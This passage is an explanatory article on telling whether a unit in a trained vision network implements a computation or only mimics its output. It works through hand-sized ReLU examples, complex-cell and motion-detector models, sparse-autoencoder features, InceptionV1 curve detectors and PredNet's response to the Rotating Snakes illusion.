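# How to tell whether a unit in a trained vision network implements a computation or only mimics its output

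## What it means for a unit to compute a function

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and turns it into a label, a prediction or some other description. People choose its layout, but a training procedure determines the rules it follows by adjusting its weights, often millions of numbers, until the outputs are correct on a large set of examples. Researchers who examine a trained network often find single units that respond in a recognisable way. One responds to curves at a particular angle, another to dogs' heads, and some respond much like cells in an animal's visual system.

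The study of units in a trained network belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. This translation can go wrong because different inner workings can produce the same response. A unit can respond exactly as a curve detector would without working the way one does.

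### Units, layers and circuits

A unit is one computing element of a network. For each image it has an activation, which is a single number. The network computes this number by multiplying each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adding up the results together with a constant, and then usually applying rectification (ReLU). An input with a positive weight excites the unit, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. ReLU leaves a positive number alone and sets a negative one to zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. Without this bend at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute an absolute value.

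Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in pixels, and each later layer takes in activations from the layers before it. Much of the work on reading networks unit by unit goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. Like most vision networks of its time, InceptionV1 is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. In such a network, "unit" can mean either the activation at one position or the whole channel, which consists of all the positions that share those weights. Anyone making a claim about a unit should state which they mean.

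The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its activation. It grows with depth: if every layer uses 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second on a patch 5 pixels wide, and a unit in the third on a patch 7 pixels wide. To find out what a unit responds to within its patch, an experimenter can vary one property of the stimulus in small steps and plot the activation against it. This plot is called a tuning curve, a tool borrowed from visual neuroscience. In one early layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one of these units, that unit's activation fell and the unit for the next orientation became active, so each unit's tuning curve for angle is hump-shaped.

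A circuit is a set of units and the weighted connections between them that together produce a response. The curve units just described are activated mostly by simpler curve and line units in earlier layers, and those units and their connections to the curve units form the circuit.

### Three claims that sound alike

"This unit computes contrast" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

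The weakest is a tested match, where the unit's output agrees with the function on the inputs that somebody tried. Every measurement of responses gives this kind of evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define behavioural interpretability as the study of input–output pairs drawn from a finite test set. That set can leave out important inputs. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Somebody who tested it only on photographs of animals would call it a cat detector, and no result would contradict them.

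A stronger claim is that the unit's output agrees with the function on every input. This claim means little until the domain is stated. Testing can establish it only if the domain is very small, since even a grey patch of 10 × 10 pixels with 256 levels of brightness allows more than 10^240 different images. For larger domains, the claim needs an argument from the weights.

The algorithm claim is that the network carries out the steps of a named procedure, so that the procedure's intermediate quantities exist inside the network and produce the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this precise by treating an algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. A network implements the algorithm if its activations can be translated into those variables in such a way that interventions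 match. This means that if you change something in the network and let it run on, the result is what the algorithm would give after the corresponding change.

The running example is a puzzle used with children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One procedure compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compares the two results. Another processes all four objects at once, reaches the final answer in a single step and copies it to the output. The two procedures always give the same answer, but only the first has a separate variable for the result on the second pair.

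A network implements a target computation when it carries out the steps of that computation, and mimics it when it produces the same outputs on the tested inputs without carrying out those steps.

This distinction is an old one in the study of vision. David Marr, who worked on both brains and machines, described information-processing devices at three levels: what the device computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its physical parts. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, but it may do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors. The function claim covers the "what" in Marr's top level, and the algorithm claim belongs to the middle level. Because many algorithms can usually compute the same function, evidence that a unit computes a function does not establish which algorithm it uses.

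### The contrast between two pixels

An example small enough to work by hand makes this easier to see. Let a and b be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, where 0 is black and no value is negative. The target computation is their contrast, |a − b|, which is the size of the difference between them, whichever is brighter. Three small networks each have an output that someone might take for this contrast.

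Network A computes the absolute difference |a − b| as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). One hidden unit computes a − b, another computes b − a, and each sets its result to zero if it is negative. The output unit adds the two. This is the standard way to build an absolute value from rectified units, and *On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* (2019) lists it among the well-known examples.

Network B computes 2·ReLU(a − b) + (b − a), which has only one rectified difference. If a is larger, the output is 2(a − b) − (a − b), which is a − b. If b is larger, the rectified part is zero and the output is b − a. B therefore agrees with A on every input. This follows from the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses to relate networks with different weights but the same function. Setting x = a − b, solving for ReLU(b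 − a) and substituting the result into A gives B.

Network C computes a + b. It adds the pixels and makes no comparison at all.

| Pixels (a, b) | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| (3, 1) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (1, 3) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

If an experimenter keeps b black and raises a step by step, the three tuning curves will be identical. For brightness values, a + b equals |a − b| plus twice the darker pixel, so C is right exactly when at least one pixel is black, as in this experiment. A single trial at (3, 1) is enough to show the error, because C gives 2 where the sum is 4. No trial can distinguish A from B by their outputs.

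Whether B is a mimic depends on whether the claim concerns the function or the algorithm. B computes |a − b| on all inputs, so a claim only that the unit computes contrast is correct. If the claim is that the unit compares the pixels in both directions and adds the two rectified results, B is a mimic, because none of its parts computes ReLU(b − a).

Adding B's rectified difference, without doubling it, to its signed difference gives ReLU(b − a), so B does contain the quantity that seemed to be missing, spread over two parts. Geiger and colleagues would allow this kind of reading because, in a network trained on the puzzle with the pairs, no set of units matched the algorithm's variables directly, and a match appeared only after rotating the layer's activations. On this reading, A and B are the same algorithm in two coordinate systems. But there has to be a limit on which translations are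 allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss Sutter and colleagues' theorem that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if any translation is allowed. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore has to specify where the intermediate quantities are supposed to be. From here on, such claims are about single units, and at that level A and B are different algorithms.

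### Three kinds of rival

A rival is another account of the unit that predicts the same responses on the tests run so far. The two-pixel example gives three kinds of rival, and ruling out each kind requires different evidence.

C is a correlated detector. It responds to something other than the target, in this case total brightness, that happened to accompany the target in the tests. Real cases are harder to spot because natural photographs are full of such correlations. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, whose activations can be highly correlated although the two differ in important ways. They also remark that people who disagree about what networks detect often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object. In principle, it is simple to tell the two apart by testing images that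 contain only one of the correlated features, such as a fur rug or a hairless dog. A correlated detector computes the wrong function, so there is always some input that would reveal the error, but someone has to test it.

B is a different algorithm for the same function, so no input will reveal the difference. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that deep networks can also compute the same function with different weights and even different numbers of layers. In a small example of theirs, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both limit a number x to the range from 0 to 1, but the first uses two hidden layers and the second uses one. Networks with different weights can still use the same algorithm. For example, doubling the weights into a rectified unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change anything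 we would call a step.

The remaining kind of rival is a relay, a unit that passes on a result computed upstream. Suppose the output of network A feeds into a further unit R with a weight of 1. Contrast is never negative, so ReLU does not change it and R's activation is exactly |a − b|. R has a perfect tuning curve, the right receptive field and the right value on every input, yet the subtraction and rectification that produce the contrast happen before R. It is therefore true that the network contains a circuit for contrast, but false that R computes the contrast. Silencing R will not reveal the mistake, because it removes the response just as silencing the real circuit would.

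*On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* notes that rectified layers can relay a value unchanged to any depth. Such relays can also be common. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took a small, artificially evolved network that draws a skull and rebuilt it in regular layers. This turned connections that had skipped layers into chains of units that simply repeat their input. In the rebuilt network, only 24 units showed a pattern that no earlier layer contained. Someone who picked a random unit from the later layers and mapped its responses would quite likely be describing a computation done in an earlier layer.

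### What depends on the answer

Most people want a claim about a unit to predict its output on new inputs. When both pixels of a bright, even patch are 5, C outputs 10, even though the patch has no contrast. Anyone who used C as a contrast detector would therefore be badly wrong on ordinary images.

This cannot happen between A and B while the inputs stay in the domain, but the domain can change. In a network where every hidden unit rectifies, B can get the signed difference to the output by carrying each pixel through its own unit, because ReLU leaves brightness values, which are never negative, unchanged. Suppose an engineer then adds a common preprocessing step that subtracts the average brightness from each image, making some pixel values negative. At (−1, 2) network A still gives the correct 3, but this version of B rectifies the −1 to 0 and gives 2. Geiger and colleagues argue more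 generally that we observe only a small sample of what a system does, and that knowing its algorithm gives some ground for predicting the rest. They add that the algorithm has to be encoded in quantities native to the way the network works. That condition seems right, because a contrived translation gives little help with new inputs even if it is exact on the old ones.

Removing the unit for ReLU(a − b) makes A and B give different outputs even on the old inputs. At (3, 1), A's output drops to 0 and B's drops to −2.

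Retraining also distinguishes A from B, which initially give the same output for every input but compute different functions after the same training. Suppose somebody wants a stronger response when the second pixel is brighter, and trains only the output weights, using only images of that kind. The target at (1, 3) is now 3 instead of 2. In A, training meets the target by raising the weight on ReLU(b − a) from 1 to 1.5, and the response at (3, 1) stays at 2. In B, training meets the target by raising the weight on the signed difference from 1 to 1.5, but the response at (3, 1) falls from 2 to 1 because the signed difference also contributes when the first pixel is brighter.

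Kumar and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. Their evolved skull network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every point on the grid. They trained a second network with the same layout to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls were effectively identical. Then they varied single weights. In the evolved network, many of the changes were orderly. The mouth opened wider or one eye winked, and the picture was still a skull. In the trained copy, they found only meaningless distortion. The experiment establishes that even when two networks' outputs match at every point, one can infer very little from the match about how either network will respond to a change in its weights. The wider conclusion that such disorder hampers learning is more an argument from the experiment than a result of it, because these networks draw one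 image each and recognise nothing, and varying a weight is not the same as retraining.

Claims about which algorithm a unit uses matter more when the network is meant to explain the brain. In 1976 and 1979, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published two different algorithms for the same problem, matching the left eye's image with the right eye's. Marr judged that experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first, and favoured something like the second. A network that only matched the function could not have helped to choose between them.

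Likewise, if a piece of neural tissue computes the contrast |a − b| by A's method, a physiologist recording with an electrode should find two groups of cells, one silent whenever b is brighter and the other silent whenever a is. If the tissue uses B's method, the physiologist should find one such group and a signal that carries the signed difference. Because a cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, that signal would have to represent negative differences some other way, perhaps by rising and falling around a resting rate.

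## Stating the claim and its rivals before testing

The claim "this unit computes contrast" is too vague to be proved wrong. It doesn't specify the formula, the images it covers or how close the match has to be, so anyone who finds a discrepancy can adjust the meaning afterwards. It is better to write down four things before running any test: the target computation as a formula with its steps; the intermediate quantities and the units that should carry them; the range of inputs and the error allowed; and the rival claims, each with a result that would exclude it.

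For network A, the two-pixel network that adds two rectified differences, the claim would be that the output equals |a − b| exactly for all brightness values, and that one hidden unit computes ReLU(a − b) and another computes ReLU(b − a). A trial with two bright pixels rules out network C, the plain sum, but ruling out network B requires inspecting the hidden units.

### Three computations from visual neuroscience

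Visual neuroscience describes several computations specifically enough to test in this way. In the table, the output signature is the pattern of responses that the computation must produce, and the internal signature is what must exist inside the network. The rival is the simplest other mechanism that produces much the same responses.

| Target computation | Formula | Output signature | Internal signature | Cheapest rival |
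|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy model of complex cells | E = A² + B², where A and B are the outputs of two filters a quarter-cycle apart | Same response at every phase; doubling the contrast quadruples it | A² and B², each of which varies with phase | A sum of rectified filters at several phases |
| Divisive normalisation | Rᵢ = zᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ zⱼ²) | Response levels off as contrast rises, and falls when a second pattern appears | The pooled sum in the denominator | A fixed saturating curve in each unit |
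| Delay-and-correlate motion detector | M = A′B − B′A, where A′ and B′ are delayed copies of the signals A and B | Sign follows the direction of motion; no response to flicker; doubling the contrast quadruples the response | The two products, before the subtraction | Delayed inhibition without multiplication |

A complex cell is a neuron in the primary visual cortex that responds to stripes at one orientation, whatever their phase (the position of the light and dark bands). A simple cell also responds to one orientation, but only at the right phase. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (2020) explains how the energy model removes the dependence on phase. For a grating of contrast C and phase φ, two filters a quarter-cycle apart give C cos φ and C sin φ. The sum of their squares is C²(cos² φ + sin² φ) = C², which doesn't depend on φ.

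Hubel and Wiesel had earlier proposed that a complex cell adds up simple cells with different preferred phases, and such a sum comes close to the same result. Four rectified filters spaced evenly round the cycle give a total between C and 1.41C, depending on the phase. With eight filters the variation shrinks to about 8%, and with sixteen to about 2%. Changing the contrast is a sharper test, because doubling it doubles the rectified sum but quadruples the energy, unless a later step takes a square root. Feature visualisation doesn't help here because, as *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) points out, the image that best activates a complex cell is a single patch of stripes, just as it is for a simple cell.

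According to *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex*, the pair of filters is probably a compact description of a much larger pool, even in the brain. The squared outputs of six evenly spaced filters also add up to a constant, so anyone making the claim has to decide before testing whether finding six would confirm or refute it.

In divisive normalisation, zᵢ is the drive to neuron i (the weighted sum of its inputs) and σ is a constant. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* puts σ at about 0.1 in the primary visual cortex, for drives between 0 and 1. A drive of 0.1 then gives a response of 0.5, and a drive of 0.5 gives 0.96. If a second pattern drives another neuron in the pool at 0.5, the first neuron's response to a drive of 0.1 drops from 0.5 to 0.04. A unit with the fixed curve z²/(σ² + z²)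 and no link to its neighbours responds identically to each pattern alone, so only presenting the patterns together can rule it out. Subtracting the neighbour's activity would also lower the response, but by the same amount at every contrast. Division raises the drive needed for half the maximum response, here from 0.1 to about 0.51.

The formula still doesn't determine the mechanism. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, analyse a circuit in which no neuron performs division. Inhibitory neurons settle at a level proportional to the denominator and weaken the feedback that amplifies the excitatory neurons. The excitatory responses match the formula once the circuit has settled, but need not match it before then. A good fit to recordings doesn't show that division takes place either. In *Learning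 divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a compact normalisation model predicted the responses of macaque neurons to natural images better than simpler models did, but less well than deep convolutional networks.

The motion detector compares signals from two neighbouring points, A and B. If a spot of brightness 1 travels from A to B in exactly the delay time, the delayed signal A′ and the current signal B are both 1 when it arrives, so the correlator's output M is 1. The opposite motion gives −1, and a flash at both points gives 0. The formula ReLU(A − B′) − ReLU(B − A′) has no multiplication, but its responses to these three stimuli, summed over time, are also 1, −1 and 0. Halving the brightness distinguishes the two, because it halves the formula's response and cuts the correlator's to a quarter. The formula is a simple version of the Barlow–Levick detector, in which a delayed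 signal suppresses the response to motion in the unwanted direction instead of enhancing the response to motion in the preferred one. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes the Barlow–Levick detector as the correlator's main competitor.

No stimulus can exclude another rival, the motion energy model. It computes (A′ + B)² + (A − B′)² for one direction and (A′ − B)² + (A + B′)² for the other, then subtracts the second from the first. The result is 4(A′B − B′A), four times the correlator's output. Tarawneh, Nityananda and colleagues (2017), in *Invisible noise obscures visible signal in insect motion detection*, note that the two models are equivalent whenever they share the same filters and those filters treat space and time separately. The models then differ only in their intermediate quantities. According to *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*,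 the energy model became prevalent because its intermediate steps appear to match steps of neural processing.

The praying mantis shows why a claim should state the range of inputs it covers. Mantises turn to follow moving stripes, best at about 0.03 cycles per degree, and hardly respond to stripes below 0.01. But Tarawneh and colleagues found that noise at 0.001 cycles per degree disrupted the response as much as equally strong noise at the best frequency. The detector multiplies its inputs, so a component that has no effect alone can still interact with one that does, and a tuning curve made with one grating at a time would not reveal that interaction.

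All three formulas also need squares, products or quotients, which weighted sums and ReLU can only approximate, and only within a limited range. For example, ½ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½) stays within 0.07 of x² between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it gives 2.5 instead of 4. So if a network is built only from these parts, a claim that a unit implements one of the formulas is false unless it allows some error and limits the input range.

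### Unit, direction, feature or population

Assigning each quantity to a single unit is an assumption. A layer of n units produces n numbers for each image, which define a point in an n-dimensional activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and a direction is any weighted combination of units. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction that a separately trained model learned. A claim about a population concerns a group of units taken together, or the subspace that several directions span.

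*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) suggested that single units were no more meaningful than random directions in activation space. The researchers compared the images that most activated each, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image classifier. In both networks, the images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a unit. But the researchers judged this by eye and examined only the strongest responses.

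*Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the judgement with a count of how many distinct visual concepts matched individual units. The experiment rotated the activation space at random and undid the rotation before the next layer, so the network's output stayed the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation reduced the count significantly in both networks tested. The activation function seems to be the reason, since *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotation did not reduce interpretability in layers without one. ReLU singles out the axes because it acts on each unit separately, and nothing in a purely linear layer does this. The 2013 result therefore does not hold for vision networks in general, although it was right that similar-looking top images prove little.

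A layer's neuron axes can be special without accounting for all of its features. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for instance, leave gaps between their preferred angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers. Each autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most features are zero for any one input.

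When Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, some matched the known curve detectors and others responded at angles between those detectors' angles. A unit that responds to two very different curves split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. In autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the shared feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the shared feature was a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton offers these results as examples and does not defend them as a general pattern. Gorton also found that a software library's copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation layer slightly differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, so a claim about a unit should name the exact copy of the network.

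An autoencoder's training starts from random values, so a feature that reflects the network ought to return when someone trains again from a different start. Often it doesn't. For DINOv2, a large vision model, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found a similarity of about 0.5 between runs that differed only in their random seed, which would mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts disappear. The remedy it proposed was to build features out of reference points in the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the apparent improvement to a shared starting point. On DINOv2's activations for images of rabbits, they measured the distance between the dictionaries from two runs, where 0 means identical:

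| Autoencoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.43 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.24 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.07 |

The ordinary autoencoder did better than the archetypal one once it had the same advantage. This result comes from one class of images, but in general, agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs started from different points.

Larger studies of language models find that stability varies greatly from feature to feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, yet the unstable features together spanned much the same subspace each time. Stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding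 Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found about 64% of features stable when the limit was 64, and about 3% when it was 256. They could predict fairly well from a single run which features would return. These percentages may not carry over to vision.

For curves, the subspace may be the better object to study. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder that selects blocks of directions instead of single ones. On InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves at every angle, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the angle went through 360°. They interpret the curve units and Gorton's features as slices of this loop, with the number of detectors depending on how finely one cuts it. That makes "missing detectors" a doubtful description of Gorton's result. However, a method that looks for blocks tends to find them, and a good reconstruction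 does not show that the next layer responds to the loop as a whole.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report causal evidence for subspaces in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, though in recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly an ablation could disable one task and spare another, with 0 meaning no separation. In networks with tanh activations, removing units scored 0.00 and removing subspaces found by rotation scored 0.37. With softplus, a smoothed form of ReLU, removing units already scored 0.59.

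In a ReLU network, it makes sense to start with single units, because each unit has its own weights and rectification. If no unit carries the quantity, the claim can be about a direction or subspace instead. The experimenter then has to show that the direction or subspace reappears across independent runs and that later layers depend on it.

### Information present, information used, and the role of a part

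Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the choice of object the first of five principles, which they draw from the history of neuroscience and of interpretability:

1. Treat the object of study as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information that a system represents from the information that its computation uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
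4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from the way the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the object of study.

They add that all these inferences depend on how the experimenter measures. The paper organises other people's experiments and does not test whether following the principles reduces mistakes, but the second and third principles are easy to check on network A.

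For the input (3, 1), its hidden units hold 2 and 0. Subtracting one from the other gives the signed difference, whose sign shows which pixel is brighter. A decoder trained on the hidden units would recover that information perfectly. But the output does not depend on it, because swapping the pixels reverses the sign and leaves the output at 2. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in people, where researchers can decode the category of an object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it.

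The output does use the size of the difference. Silencing the ReLU(a − b) unit at (3, 1) reduces the output to 0, so the unit matters, but silencing a unit that carried the whole contrast would do the same. The predictions differ at (1, 3), where silencing the ReLU(a − b) unit leaves the output at 2, while silencing a unit for the whole contrast would reduce it to 0.

The fourth principle concerns arrangements that no single intervention reveals. In mice preparing a movement, both halves of a motor area hold the plan. Activity recovers after researchers briefly silence one half, but not after they silence both, which indicates that either half can restore the other. For the fifth principle, Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, whose features changed between runs while the subspaces stayed the same.

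### A claim written out in full

The following claim concerns an imaginary convolutional ReLU network. Someone has noticed that channel 40 in its third layer responds almost equally to vertical stripes whatever their phase.

> In this saved copy of the network, channel 40 of layer 3, at the central position and after ReLU, implements the energy model for vertical stripes with a period of 8 pixels. Its activation is k(A² + B²), where A and B are the outputs of two specified filters a quarter-cycle apart and k is a constant fitted on separate images. The claim covers gratings of any orientation and phase, pairs of gratings, and patches of natural photographs, all in greyscale and at contrasts from 5% to 50%. The error may not exceed 5% of the largest response. Within the same error, a weighted sum of eight listed units in layer 2 gives A², and a weighted sum of eight others gives B². If the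 response to the preferred grating falls to zero at some phase, the channel is acting as a single filter. If doubling the contrast from 25% to 50% raises the response less than threefold, a sum of rectified filters is the better account. If horizontal stripes activate the channel as strongly as vertical ones, it measures contrast in general. If a single unit in layer 2 already gives the same response at every phase, the channel may only be a relay. Any of these results would refute the claim. Silencing the eight units for A² must leave kB², so the response to the preferred grating should fall to zero at two phases in each cycle and stay unchanged at the two phases midway between them. If it falls by the same fraction at every phase, the claim is false, however large the fall. The claim does not extend to colour, to other channels or to complex cells in any animal.

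## Choosing stimuli that separate the rivals

A stimulus is useful when the target computation and a rival predict different responses to it. The claim about channel 40 allows an error of 5% of the largest response, so sweeping the phase of a grating may not exclude a sum of many rectified filters, whose response can vary with phase by less than that. A large enough change in contrast will exclude one of the two. Suppose both accounts fit the response at 50% contrast, and call that response 1. At 45% contrast the energy model predicts 0.81 and the rectified sum 0.90, so a measured 0.855 would be within the allowed error of both. At 25% they predict 0.25 and 0.50, and no response is within the allowed error of both. To guarantee that at least one account is excluded, the predictions have to differ by more than twice the allowed error.

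An experimenter can also look for two stimuli for which a rival gives the same output. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on parasol cells, which carry signals out of the retina. The physiologists showed a natural image and then a "linear equivalent", which should produce the same response in any cell that only takes a weighted sum of the light. For two equally weighted pixels, (3, 1) and (2, 2) are linear equivalents. Network C, the plain sum, gives 4 for both, but the contrast is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

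Ordinary photographs are often poor at separating the rivals. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that networks that classify a collection of images accurately must mostly agree on further images from it, whatever features they rely on. Their example is a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting traces of the camera.

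### A curve detector in InceptionV1

The curve detectors are probably the best-characterised units in InceptionV1, in Gorton's judgement. The researchers who examined their responses in 2020 concentrated on unit 3b:379, which is channel 379 of the layer mixed3b and one of ten curve units there. They separated four claims that people tend to run together:

- **Causality:** the unit responds to curves and not to something that accompanies them.
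- **Generality:** it responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** it has no other meaningful function.
- **Family:** the curve units together cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded varied images. But such images only show what activates the unit most strongly. The unit might respond weakly to something quite different, so the researchers also sampled photographs from across the whole range of its activations.

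The unit fired in 11% of cases. When it fired strongly, the image usually contained a curve at the preferred angle. When it fired weakly, the curve was too flat, tilted or broken. Images near the firing threshold mostly contained straight lines. The most negative values before ReLU came from curves more than 45° away from the preferred angle.

Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, so it might detect clocks rather than curves. To find out what in each photograph caused the response, the researchers traced it back one layer. Each earlier unit contributes its activation times its weight to the value before ReLU, and images made from these contributions showed curves. That is some evidence against a clock detector, but the rim of a clock is a curve, so a photograph of a clock is a bad stimulus for telling a clock detector from a curve detector.

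Next, one of the researchers labelled more than 800 images, a fixed number drawn at random from each band of activation, without seeing the unit's activations. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. They matched activation well, but the labeller found no curve in a good many images that activated the unit. Tracing the response back revealed subtle curves in many of these images, and the labeller had also begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. The labeller may well have missed curves that were there, but the researchers re-examined the disagreements with a tool that highlights whatever excited the unit, which favours the claim that it detects curves. A second blind labeller would have been a fairer check.

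Strong responses are also so rare that they are invisible in a plot of how often each activation occurs. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the expected activation. A level of 1,000 that occurs at one position in a thousand then counts as much as a level of 10 that occurs at a hundred in a thousand. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. They may be right, but 45% is large enough to include a second function, and these photographs support the claim of purity least.

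Drawings gave stronger evidence of causality and generality. A drawn curve has a known angle and radius and comes without a clock face, fur or a background. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the photographs. A clock detector should not respond that strongly to them. The researchers also varied the drawings' colour and whether the shapes were filled, and the results were consistent with the claim that such details matter little.

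The drawings left one serious rival explanation, which is that the unit might detect any shape at the right orientation. It tolerates a wide range of radii and responds weakly even to a straight edge at that angle. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight arms. The unit responded when either arm lay along the preferred curve, and most strongly to the corner that looked most like that curve. Then they rounded the corner off in stages until it became an arc. The peak response rose at every stage, which we wouldn't expect if only orientation mattered.

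So roundness affects the unit's response. The unit might still respond more strongly to some other rounded shape that wasn't in the series, and because the series measures only the output, it can't show how the unit combines earlier signals into a curve response.

Two results count against a simple description of the unit. When the researchers varied angle and radius in small steps, barely visible changes moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Responds to curves near this angle" therefore summarizes the unit's behavior across many drawings fairly well but poorly predicts its response to any one of them, and a formula required to predict activations within 5% would probably fail. The unit also responds more strongly to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers listed several possible reasons but did not settle on one.

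The ten units fall short of the family claim because they leave gaps, which Gorton's sparse-autoencoder features partly filled. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a tuning test with curves on a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and exchanges information between them. Curve features in the network's second layer together covered all angles. This supports the family claim in another kind of network, but a tuning curve for angle can't rule out the orientation rival without a further test using corners.

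The transformer also had a feature for L-shaped corners, which responded only if the corner was well aligned with the grid of patches. Shifting the drawing by a few pixels would reveal this, but someone who always drew the corner in the same place would miss it.

Using drawings alone can be misleading. With drawings, unit 406 in mixed4a, the next layer of InceptionV1, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it was better described as a detector for the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. An experimenter can use drawings to test rival explanations they have already thought of, and photographs are a good source of new ones.

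### Networks that predict motion in still pictures

An illusion separates two accounts that make the same predictions for nearly all other stimuli. The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of rings made of repeating black, blue, white and yellow elements. Most people see the rings turn, but a system that tracked physical motion perfectly would detect no motion.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain's visual system predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only the errors. The team trained PredNet on footage from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. After twenty frames of a turning propeller, the trained network predicted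 frames that continued the rotation in the right direction. The team then gave it twenty identical frames of the Rotating Snakes and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next. In those frames, the rings turned in the direction that people see.

The experiment had a good control, a picture with the same shapes and colours arranged so that people see it as still. In a version with four rings, the average predicted movement was 0.081 pixels for the illusion and 0.013 for the control, which rules out a network that predicts rotation for any coloured ring. Watanabe and colleagues took the result as support for predictive coding as one basis of the illusion, though they noted that the network predicted rotation in all four rings at once, whereas people do not see rotation in a ring they are attending to. The team's later data release, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding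 Deep Neural Network*, reports that an error in the training video repeated some frames, and it supplies a model trained on corrected footage.

In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) tested a corrected model from the same team on a much wider set of stimuli. They also trained ten more networks of the same design on the same video, each starting from different random weights.

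| Still image | People | Original team's network | Ten retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Rotating Snakes | Counterclockwise | Counterclockwise | 4 counterclockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
| Symmetric control | No motion | No rotation | No rotation in any |
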